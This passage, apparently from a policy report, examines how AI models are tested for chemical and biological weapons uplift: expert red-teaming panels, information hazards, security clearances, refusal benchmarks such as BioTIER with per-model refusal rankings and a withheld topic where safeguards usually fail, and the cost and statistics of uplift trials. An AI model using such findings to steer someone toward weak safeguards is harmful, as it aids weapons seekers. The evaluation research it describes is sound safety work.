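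The table lists fewer people who judge a model. MCNAIR estimates that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts when it found that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons, and urges the company to enlist more. If that estimate is right, the panel had shrunk since April, while the judgement had become harder. The exercises for Mythos 5.2 were larger than the previous ones. If Frontier Design again paired each scientist with a model specialist, the 16 participants in each exercise would include eight scientists, up from five or six.

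Chemistry especially needs more experts to judge models. Anthropic's chemical red-teamers rated Mythos 5 at or near the level of a specialist, and occasionally close to a world-leading one. That was higher than the biologists' median rating, yet only three chemists judged the model's successor.

### Who can recognise a world-leading specialist

A model meets the CB-2 threshold if it can replace "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". According to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, Anthropic adopted this wording in its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 and called it a clarification of what the threshold had always meant. The wording makes the threshold easier to understand, but it also makes testing harder because the people best placed to judge whether a model meets it are themselves world-leading specialists.

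The top score on the red-teamers' uplift scale, a 4 for insight that few experts could offer, is similarly hard to assign correctly. A competent but ordinary microbiologist may give a 4 to an idea that is merely new to her, or a 1 to a good idea that sounds wrong. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet rated a model at the top level, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the experts would have recognized such an insight.

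Better experts would help, but they might still disagree. When Anthropic's expert red-teamers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, some saw improved knowledge of certain aspects of weapons, while others stressed the critical mistakes it still made.

Reviewers who are not top scientists can still look for failures that an ordinary specialist would recognise. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures for yield and dose that turned out to be guesses. A model that makes such mistakes can't substitute for a great scientist. Anthropic has relied heavily on this kind of evidence, together with the models' weak ideas and poor strategic judgement, to conclude that its models fall short of CB-2. It cited some of the same weaknesses for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Once models stop making visible mistakes, reviewers will need much more expertise to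 justify the same conclusion.

The crop-protection exercise offers another way around the shortage, because it doesn't require experts on weapons. If the generalists do as well as the specialists, the model has apparently supplied the knowledge the generalists lacked. Anthropic could recruit world leaders for this because the task was defensive. Two of the biologists in the exercise for Mythos 5 were leading experts on rice blast, the fungal disease used in the exercise.

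Someone still has to grade the work. With Mythos 5.1, the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' submissions from the generalists'. The model may have closed the gap, or the graders may have missed differences that a better expert would have seen. There is some evidence for the second explanation, because the specialists noticed something the model had not flagged, a trade-off between several resistance genes that act on connected pathways. Frontier Design thought that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise, but that specialists kept a modest edge in catching such details. In one of the exercises for Mythos 5.2, a team of experts on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, submitted the highest-rated report, according to the card that thezvi quotes. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. When all the plans are that weak, knowing which group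 did better is little help in judging whether the model could replace a specialist who can produce a workable one.

A design test scored against unpublished laboratory data avoids relying on human judgement, but it is narrow. It can measure whether a model predicts which virus shells will assemble, but not whether it would choose a sensible research programme or abandon a bad one. Anthropic's reviewers found the models weakest at those decisions. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have crossed the threshold, and doubts that its methods would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

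### Why a qualified person might decline

System cards don't describe the people who declined to take part in testing, so the evidence about unwillingness is indirect. Some of what follows is inferred from the terms on which testers work.

Pay is probably not the main obstacle to recruiting testers for a short exercise. MCNAIR puts the wage of Anthropic's research scientists in machine learning and biology at the equivalent of about $150 to $250 an hour. A biologist paid at that rate would earn $2,400 to $4,000 for a 16-hour exercise, though Anthropic has not said what it pays its testers. Over a 2,000-hour working year, the same rate comes to $300,000 to $500,000, well above what most universities pay a biologist.

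Developers can hire the people who might otherwise have assessed their models from outside. Soder and Oueslati point out that large companies can bring expertise in-house, whereas smaller ones depend on external experts. Anthropic already has internal specialists who red-team its models, and for Mythos 5.1 it also used its own STEM Fellows for the first time. The fellows tried to design a novel or enhanced agent, but their plans were only marginally feasible. A scientist who joins a developer may well increase the amount of testing, but she can no longer independently evaluate that company's models.

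Limits on publishing are likely to matter more to academics. An external evaluator who needs to see commercial secrets has to agree to protect them, and some findings would be too dangerous to publish. A virologist could spend several days testing a model and be unable to publish what she found or even discuss it with colleagues. Writing questions for a public benchmark is more attractive in this respect, which may help to explain why SecureBio could recruit 68 people.

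Concern for their reputations may also deter experts. An expert whose work supports a reassuring system card lends the company some of her credibility but has little control over how the company uses it. If a later model proves dangerous, the association could embarrass her. Red-teamers also face legal risk, because writing down a realistic attack scenario could lead to harm if the document leaked. A cautious university lawyer might advise against taking part, and a government specialist would need to be sure that her answers revealed nothing secret.

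Conflicts of interest rule out some willing testers. SecureBio has tested models for OpenAI before release, and Anthropic's model cards include its tests. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that the EU's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological tests, its second major government contract after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that will supply the AI Office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Working for both developers and governments does not prove bias, and experience with several developers probably makes SecureBio a better tester.

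A strict rule on independence could still exclude the most experienced testers first. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules that make contractual relationships a factor in judging the independence of experts the Commission appoints. The AI Office's workshop was about standards for evaluators hired by developers, and the draft rules need not apply to them. But both groups would come from much the same small field.

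Many people have still agreed to take part. Leading plant scientists spent two days on the crop exercise, and some red-teamers came back for a second model. For its 2025 trial, Anthropic recruited participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and had Deloitte grade the plans. There was little competition among developers for these people at the time. The Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trial for any of the six other companies it examined (DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu). Most companies had apparently not run a trial, so the small number of trials in 2025 is not evidence that experts refused to take part.

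### Whether ordinary scientists could do the grading

There are thousands of ordinary virologists, and proxy tasks are harmless, so developers could have them grade the model's answers and reserve the few specialists for the rest. The argument for a shortage holds only if these virologists cannot do most of the work.

Scientists without weapons experience could do a large part of the testing. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) much more informative about real biological risk than the other common benchmarks, partly because it targets the practical know-how needed to create animal pathogens. Working virologists supplied that know-how without needing experience in building weapons. Ordinary scientists can also set human baselines and check calculations. Anthropic's chemists found that Mythos 5 made arithmetic errors and could not reliably write correct molecular notation,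 and any competent chemist could have found the same.

The first difficulty is that the task covers more fields than one specialist usually knows. In Anthropic's attack-scenario trial for Mythos 5, the teams felt that the model helped them most with delivery and dissemination and least with acquisition and production. An ordinary virologist knows a good deal about producing viruses but usually little about dispersing them, and so is least able to check the part of the plan where the teams reported the most help. Similarly, a synthetic chemist can tell whether a reaction makes sense, but the plans in the chemical trial ran into problems of physics and scale, which someone who has worked in chemical defence or industrial production would be better able to judge.

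Ordinary graders also struggle when the model knows more than they do. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* notes that models now outperform some specialists on VCT questions from their own fields. A grader who knows less than the model needs an answer key, but keys exist only for problems that someone has already solved, and most of the problems CB-2 covers are unsolved. Without a key, even specialists can be imprecise. The graders of the crop exercise for Mythos 5 estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

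Finally, the proxy tasks have to be chosen by people who understand weapons well enough to know which step in making one each task represents. This may not require many specialists, or much of their time for each model. A small group could select the tasks and write the marking schemes, and hundreds of ordinary scientists could then take the tests and mark the answers. The specialists would have to explain what a good answer looks like without revealing why it matters.

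## Hazardous information and security clearance

Specialists who withhold their reasons may be following any of several rules, which people often group together as "sensitive information". Some facts would help an attacker, while others belong to a government or a company or fall under export law. Each rule excludes different people, and a single evaluation can be subject to all of them.

The philosophy paper *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without details, because a skilled person can work them out once she knows that something is possible. An attention hazard can arise even from public facts, because pointing out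 the most promising of the many ways to do harm saves an attacker a long search.

Chem-bio evaluations are awkward to publish because a good one concentrates on the steps at which attackers fail, and its results show where a model now helps. Even if every fact in it is already in a library, the collection would still be useful to an attacker. Secrecy also has a risk, which Bostrom points out: an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

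Bostrom's definition is broad enough to cover a company's fear of losing its intellectual property. RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, uses a narrower category in the working paper *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). The category covers information that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, agriculture or national security on a large scale. The paper's main historical example is al-Qaeda, whose deputy leader started an anthrax programme after reading Western biomedical publications. His people used the open literature to set up a rudimentary laboratory but never carried out an attack.

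Information is classified only if a government formally decides that it is secret. In the United States, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A university virologist's own knowledge and a chatbot's answers are therefore usually unclassified, however dangerous they are. Export controls restrict who can receive certain technical information. American rules treat sharing controlled information with a foreign colleague as an export to her home country, even if both people work in the same building, but they exempt published information and most basic research. Trade secrets belong to companies and include how a developer trained its model.

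| Kind of information | Who restricts it | Whom this excludes | How to get access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | Whoever holds it | Anyone the holder does not trust | The holder's own vetting |
| Classified | A government | Anyone without a clearance and a need to know | Sponsorship and official vetting |
| Export-controlled | A government | Many foreign nationals | A licence or an exemption |
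| Trade secret | A company | Competitors and other outsiders | A confidentiality agreement |

Much of the information that chemical and biological weapons risk testers handle is hazardous but unclassified, so the law often lets whoever holds it decide who else can see it. Unlike an American contractor who loses a security clearance, a researcher who asks for a dangerous set of test questions and gets no reply cannot appeal.

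### Handling a test from start to finish

The first precaution is to assess a project's hazards before anyone writes a question. RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* describes a procedure in which the head of a project fills in a form on likely hazards while drafting the proposal, completes a second part within eight weeks of starting, and repeats both at the end. Reviewers place the project on a five-by-five grid of probability and impact. Most projects should pass quickly, but a few may have to withhold their methods or data, and in rare cases stop. The procedure takes staff time and assumes an institution with managers and an independent review body, which a scientist working alone doesn't have.

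Writing the questions takes extra people because someone has to check how dangerous each one is. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a SecureBio test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests while still answering harmless ones. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts. Each prompt then went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. The writers sorted the prompts by danger: 249 concern a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, 149 concern research with both good and bad uses, and 144 are harmless.

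The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) advises sharing private test datasets only with developers, evaluators and national security officials who need them for a decision. SecureBio offers its BioTIER data on request to organisations "with a track record in AI safety research", which excludes competent university departments that are new to the subject. Access is restricted partly because the data is hazardous and partly because a test stops working if a developer trains a model on its questions. SecureBio keeps some prompts back to detect such training. Secure storage also costs money. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) urges the US AI Safety Institute to build cybersecurity alongside every new test method.

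Running the test weakens that control, because a question sent to a commercial model passes through the developer's computers. SecureBio ran BioTIER on 52 models from ten developers, ten times per prompt, and used a panel of three commercial models to judge whether most of the answers were refusals. An evaluator who wants to keep questions from every developer can test only open-weight models, run on its own machines. The answers also need protection, because if a model complies, the evaluator ends up with hundreds of pages that may be more dangerous than the questions. If the evaluator has no agreement with the developer, the developer's filters may block the questions, or the evaluator may lose its account.

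Secrecy uses up expert time, most clearly in grading. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of one model on 1,010 prompts about bacterial threats. The prompts have no answer key, which makes them less hazardous to share but means that a computer can't simply mark the responses. Fifteen specialists marked them instead, including microbiologists and people who knew about biodefence or how terrorists and states run covert operations. Each specialist rated roughly 200 to 400 responses on accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger and how likely a user would be to accept them. At five minutes a response, 300 responses would take 25 hours.

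The graders worked online on their own schedules, which kept the cost down. If the project had put them all in a secure room, it would have needed 15 specialists who could travel for most of a working week, and it would have had trouble using people with jobs elsewhere.

The most detailed public guidance comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which sets out three levels of disclosure for reporting biological tests. The public should be told the research question, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations, and be shown an example question with details such as a virus's name removed. Only trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, should see full threat models and detailed methods. Specific weaknesses in a model should stay private until the developer has fixed them or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

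The Forum reached these reporting rules through discussions among its members, which are AI developers, and calls them preliminary. The rules do not cover chemistry, where readers might expect them to matter at least as much. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*, the Forum publishes material on AI and biological threats only after domain experts have reviewed it.

The Forum advises keeping the detailed methods of uplift trials within trusted networks or entirely private, so the public would know least about some of the strongest evidence. It also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, whereas researchers may withhold most details when a model crosses a threshold. Outsiders could then check reassuring results but would have to take alarming ones on trust. This is better than the reverse, because a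 developer has little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product.

### How a clearance works

An American scientist cannot apply for a security clearance on her own. A government agency, or a contractor already cleared for secret work, has to sponsor her for a job that requires one. The employer usually needs its own clearance, which also requires a sponsor. A new testing company therefore has to persuade the government that it needs access to classified information before it can show how it would use that information.

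Only US citizens can hold a full US security clearance. The government occasionally gives foreigners limited access for a particular task, but not to top secret material. This restriction matters in AI and biology because American laboratories employ many scientists from abroad. In the United Kingdom, as in the United States, an employer has to sponsor the applicant. Applicants normally need to have lived in the UK for about five years for Security Check, the usual level for secret material, or ten for Developed Vetting, which covers top secret material.

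Applicants for a US security clearance fill in a long questionnaire about their past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, finances and any drug use. Investigators check the answers, and officials decide whether to trust the applicant. A 2004 law set a target of 60 days on average for the fastest 90% of cases, but the government has often missed it by a wide margin. According to official figures from late 2024, the fastest 90% of contractor cases took roughly eight months for a top secret clearance and four to five months for a secret one. Waiting times change from quarter to quarter, so current ones may differ.

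Developers release new models faster than scientists can get top secret clearances. A scientist who applied for one when SecureBio received GPT-5.5 in April 2026 would probably still have been waiting in July, when OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6. Therefore, developers that need cleared experts quickly have to find people who already hold a clearance, most of whom work for the government or its contractors.

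A developer that hires an expert with a security clearance may still not get the assessment it wants. A government chemist might read a model's plan and see that the fourth step would fail. If she knows this only from classified experiments, telling an uncleared engineer that the step is wrong would reveal what the experiments found. Telling him that the other steps are sound might reveal even more. Citing a leaked document would not solve the problem, because leaked information remains classified. Her duty of secrecy also continues after she leaves her job.

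Declining to comment may also reveal hazardous information. If an expert freely discusses nine steps of a model's plan but won't discuss the tenth, the engineer learns which step matters. She could instead give the whole plan a single rating, but then the engineer can't tell which of the model's errors she noticed or whether she misunderstood the answer, and he can't improve the test. She can explain her reasoning fully if the same point appears in a textbook, or if the developer has staff with security clearance and a suitable place to meet.

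It is hard for outsiders to judge how often this happens. An expert can explain many of the faults that Anthropic's reviewers reported, such as tenfold scaling errors, without classified information. The difficulty is probably greater in chemistry, because much of the recent experience with real chemical agents comes from government programmes. It should also grow as models improve, if only people with classified knowledge would recognise the remaining mistakes.

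### What outsiders cannot check

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 language models for seven kinds of risk, including chemical and biological weapons. The Chinese laboratory acknowledged that it had no comprehensive uplift studies and no access to more hazardous private datasets such as SecureBio's VCT. It used public benchmarks as proxies.

The proxies were too easy. On the biology questions of WMDP, the textbook-style quiz, every model beat the expert score of 60.5%, and one with only 7 billion parameters scored 73.5%. In chemistry, the expert score was 43.3%, and the weakest model scored 53.2%. Both expert scores came from just two people. Some other tests had no expert score, so Shanghai AI Lab provisionally assumed 80%. It concluded that it could not rule out that most of the models had crossed its early-warning line, and that it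 would need a more detailed assessment to say more.

VCT would probably have separated the stronger models from the weaker ones, because models' scores on it still differed widely in mid-2025. But the case does not prove that anyone refused the laboratory access. SecureBio had published the test only in April 2025, the laboratory considered no models released after 10 July, and its report does not mention a request for access. The Frontier Model Forum has said that academic researchers can use VCT. A Chinese laboratory might still find it hard to gain the trust of an American non-profit that guards hazardous questions, and this one may not have asked for access.

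Other testers have withheld results rather than questions. Ackerman and colleagues do not name the model they tested because, they say, it refused so few prompts that publicising its performance could be an information hazard. The worry is reasonable, but without the name nobody else can put the same prompts to the same model to check the ratings. The model was open-source, and the Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to name a model that is already public so that outside security experts can help fix the problem.

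Marshall and colleagues made the opposite choice and published a ranking of all 52 models by how often they refused dangerous requests, from 96.4% of the time down to 5.6%. People looking for a permissive model can read the ranking, as can regulators and customers. It is hard to see how both decisions could be right, and the case for publishing the BioTIER ranking is stronger, because an attacker can find compliant models by trying a few, whereas a regulator needs a systematic comparison.

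SecureBio did withhold one important finding. A single topic accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. The BioTIER paper calls the topic "CA-1" and does not say what it is. Naming it would be a clear attention hazard, because attackers would learn where almost every safeguard fails. A developer can presumably ask SecureBio what the topic is, but an independent biologist can't judge whether it is as dangerous as SecureBio thinks.

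### Does secrecy protect established testers?

These cases support the argument that secrecy favours the organisations already doing the work. Outsiders who cannot see a test's questions cannot repeat the test or find mistakes in its answer key. Without published criticism, an established tester can keep its reputation even if its test is poor. Newcomers also struggle to gain the experience they need to get access, as they do under the European code. Reed and colleagues argue that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

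The argument is strongest on access, because SecureBio's requirement of a track record, though sensible for each request, puts every newcomer at a disadvantage. It is weaker on replication, because outsiders would struggle to reproduce results even if they had every question. When SecureBio retested four models on BioTIER in July 2026, weeks after the first run, three had changed considerably. One refused 28 percentage points more of the dangerous prompts, and the other two refused 12 and 15 points fewer. An outsider who got a different result in July could not have told whether SecureBio had made a mistake in May or the safeguards had changed since.

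Testing AI models with harmless proxies would remove much of the need for secrecy. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends one such proxy for models that design proteins or genomes. Developers could test these models for dangerous abilities using the viral data in a public collection of 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, have already run a similar test, comparing a version trained on certain viral sequences with one trained without them. They found that leaving the sequences out made the model worse at predictions about viruses without unduly harming its other work. Anyone with the data and both models could repeat the comparison.

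Ackerman and colleagues object that tests using harmless substitutes can mislead. There is less public information about laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen than with a common laboratory bacterium, but often much more about its history as a weapon. Testing a model on the bacterium may therefore overestimate or underestimate its skill with the pathogen. Substitutes are probably good enough for testing general laboratory skill, which is also where most outside checking could take place, but they cannot adequately replace questions about weapons themselves.

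Tiered access, in which people see more as they prove themselves trustworthy, suits those questions better. It already exists informally, but its weakness is that the holder of the information decides who qualifies. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement. Such an agreement helps the forum's member companies but does little for a university outside it. Checking applicants is also difficult. Marshall and colleagues, discussing access to models, note that people can share credentials and that identity is easier to verify than intentions. Tiered access would be fairer to newcomers if it had published criteria, a deadline for replies and a decision-maker who was not a potential competitor.

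A secure test site would let outsiders examine the questions without taking them away. Statistical agencies similarly let approved researchers analyse confidential records in a controlled setting, where staff check what they take out. A visiting virologist could look for errors in an answer key, rerun a sample of prompts and publish the number of faults she found, but not the faults themselves. The site would need staff, secure computers and the developer's permission to run the model there. It would not solve the government chemist's problem unless everyone in the room had a clearance.

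The remaining option is for a trusted third party to check the work on everyone's behalf. STREAM, the reporting standard, already allows this for details too hazardous to publish. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security goes further, suggesting that the government or another third party provide a standard set of tests, so that developers don't each have to invent their own and someone can correct the tests centrally. Its proposal covers only biological models, although the government had also asked about chemical ones.

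A reviewer of this kind could inspect even results too alarming to publish, and one team of specialists could check several companies' tests. But setting up a review body doesn't guarantee that it works. RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* describes the record of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on risky biological research. Critics say that the board was meant to be on call to help with difficult experiments, but that the government rarely consulted it and it has not offered such help since a controversy over bird flu research in 2012. The board complained that federal reviews were slow and opaque and caught only a small fraction of the relevant work. A review body for AI tests would have to reach a verdict in the weeks before a release, and it would need some of the same cleared specialists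 that developers and governments already struggle to spare.

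## What an uplift trial costs

An uplift trial that gives novices harmless proxy tasks doesn't need anyone with a security clearance, and its organisers can publish almost everything about it. It can still be a large undertaking. In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran the largest such trial yet in a physical laboratory, with 153 participants over eight weeks. Its results and total cost are public, so it is the best available guide to what this kind of evidence costs.

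### The Active Site trial

Active Site tested whether language models help people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid. Three core tasks followed: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting cells to produce a virus that does not cause disease. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The tasks used unrelated materials so that completing them all would not produce anything dangerous.

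The participants came from the Boston area and were mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the second group. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

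Each participant then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory at biosafety level 2 (BSL-2), the second-lowest of four containment levels. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to find their own protocols and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Participants knew whether they had a model, but the scientists who assessed their samples and the people who analysed the data did not. Two coordinators collected the samples and shuffled those of the two groups together. This practice, called blinding, prevents assessors' expectations from affecting the results. Active Site also preregistered the trial, putting its main outcome and statistical test on record before the work began so that it could not later choose whichever result looked best. It did change some details, such as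 lowering the threshold for virus production after the study and switching to a statistical test better suited to small numbers. It made both changes before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group.

Four people with models and five without succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. The success rates for individual tasks below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary of the trial.

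| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference for growing cells comes closest, and participants with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was significant, at 80% against 62.5%. But Hong and colleagues made a dozen comparisons without adjusting for the number, so this result is only suggestive.

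The two groups differ more clearly in how far people got. Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps follow one another and a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead.

After seeing how few people had finished, the team also pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. Its best estimate was that language models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Because this analysis was post hoc, it deserves less weight than the preregistered result. Together, the results suggest that the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little and very probably did not transform what they could do.

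The chat records help explain why. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models first requested materials sooner, but they requested the right ones no sooner. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Users may be partly at fault, since 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. But the people who used models most were not clearly better at growing cells than those who used them least.

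The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified the DNA assembly and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

### What forecasters had expected

Most experts had expected the models to help much more than they did. During the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its outcome: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% success for the internet group and 27% for the model group (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

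The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. Only 17 virologists took part, so the differences between the groups could be due to chance, and they do not establish that virologists have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. The survey does suggest that knowing a subject well does not guarantee good judgement about how much a model would help a novice. Developers rely on that judgement whenever they ask a red-teamer to rate uplift.

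The result shifted some forecasts slightly. Before it came out, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Afterwards the median was 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, they put the risk at 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore have only roughly doubled their original estimate, presumably because an attacker would still face all the other steps.

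The forecasters expected a success rate of 7% if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their forecast for the first trial was too high, but these later ones may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than forecast.

### Where the money went

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, puts its cost at $1.9 million in an essay for METR. The trial also took four people's dedicated work for more than a year, although the laboratory sessions lasted only eight weeks. The team spent the rest of the time designing and testing the tasks, getting approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee, and recruiting participants.

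For 153 participants, $1.9 million is about $12,400 each, or about $80 for each hour a participant was scheduled to be in the laboratory. Only part of that can have gone to the participants. They were paid by the hour and attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, so at the Massachusetts minimum wage of $15 an hour, they would have earned roughly $340,000 in total, less than a fifth of the $1.9 million. Active Site may well have paid more, and it added a bonus for finishing.

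For future trials, the important distinction is between fixed and marginal costs. Fixed costs, such as writing the protocol, piloting the tasks, building the system that hides who is in which group and setting up the firewalls, are about the same for 50 participants as for 500. Marginal costs are what each additional participant adds, such as wages, materials, sample tests and a share of the safety officers' time. Righetti says that most of the trial's costs were fixed, and that giving existing participants another model to use adds little to the cost.

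He compares the trial with two of the benchmarks that developers rely on. He estimates that VCT cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. By these estimates, a trial costs about as much as LAB-Bench and several times as much as VCT.

A developer can run a benchmark on every new model for almost nothing, but has to recruit new people for each trial. Righetti argues, however, that models now outperform experts on most benchmarks within months, and a developer that wants reassurance then has to pay for a new benchmark.

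A leading AI company could easily afford $1.9 million, but a university department or a small non-profit would need a grant, as Active Site did. Its money came from the AI developers' Frontier Model Forum and two philanthropies, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Two of the three funders had seats on the advisory board and were consulted on parts of the trial's design, but had no authority over it.

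### How many people a trial needs

Active Site had planned for a clearer answer. Based on pilot work, it expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, a gap that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. But the tasks were much harder than expected. For example, the team had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would complete the DNA assembly, but 18% did.

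When so few people succeed, chance has a large effect. In a group of 76 with a true success rate of 6.6%, about five people will succeed on average, but one or nine would not be very surprising. Doubling the rate would add only about five successes, a difference that is hard to tell from luck.

The standard formula for comparing two success rates shows how many people a trial needs. The example that follows is an illustration and not Active Site's own calculation. It assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real:

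$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with a model, and *p̄* is the average of the two. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 from the 80% power. The difference between the rates appears squared at the bottom, so halving the effect that a trial should detect means recruiting roughly four times as many people. Starting from the 6.6% that Active Site observed in the internet group, the results are:

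| Effect to detect | Success rate with a model | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rise of 15 points | 21.6% | 83 | 166 |
| A doubling | 13.2% | 320 | 640 |
| A 1.42-fold rise | 9.4% | 1,500 | 3,000 |

Active Site's trial was nearly large enough for the first row, so its main result is evidence against a big effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better. A rise of 15 points is well outside that range, though a doubling, which would be a rise of 6.6 points, is just inside it.

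At $12,400 each, the 640 people needed to detect a doubling would cost $7.9 million. That overstates the price, because the team would do some of the work only once, however many people took part. Righetti says that "most" of the $1.9 million was fixed. If the fixed share was half, the lowest that "most" could mean, each extra participant would add about $6,200 and the larger trial would cost about $4.9 million. If it was three-quarters, the trial would cost about $3.4 million.

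These estimates may be somewhat low, because some fixed costs rise once a trial is large enough. Active Site already ran a morning and an afternoon shift. To fit in more than four times as many people, it would have to rent more laboratories, with more equipment and supervisors, or run the trial in rounds over about eight months. If it ran the trial in rounds, the first and last participants would use different models. Even in eight weeks, Active Site added two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

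A cheaper way to get a clear answer is to measure something that more people can do. Detecting a 1.42-fold improvement in growing cells, where 55% of the internet group succeeded, would take about 63 people per group instead of 1,500. But someone who can grow cells is still far from being able to make a virus. Unless a funder can pay for a very large trial, it has to choose between a precise answer about one step and a vague answer about the whole sequence.

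Stricter standards of proof would raise all these numbers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends accepting only a 0.5% risk of a false alarm for new claims about what AI causes, instead of the usual 5%. In the example, the number per group needed to detect a doubling would rise from 320 to about 540. The stricter standard makes sense for a scientific literature in which many findings fail to replicate. It is less suitable for safety decisions, where missing a real danger may be worse than raising a false alarm, and where the added expense could prevent a trial from being run at all.

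### Cheaper designs

Three other kinds of trial cost less because they use fewer people, less time or no laboratory.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. Los Alamos recruited ten of its employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Their task was to make a common laboratory bacterium produce a precursor of insulin, which takes about three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

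On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without had finished, and chemical analysis confirmed the product for three with the model and two without. Experts gave hints to anyone in either group who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

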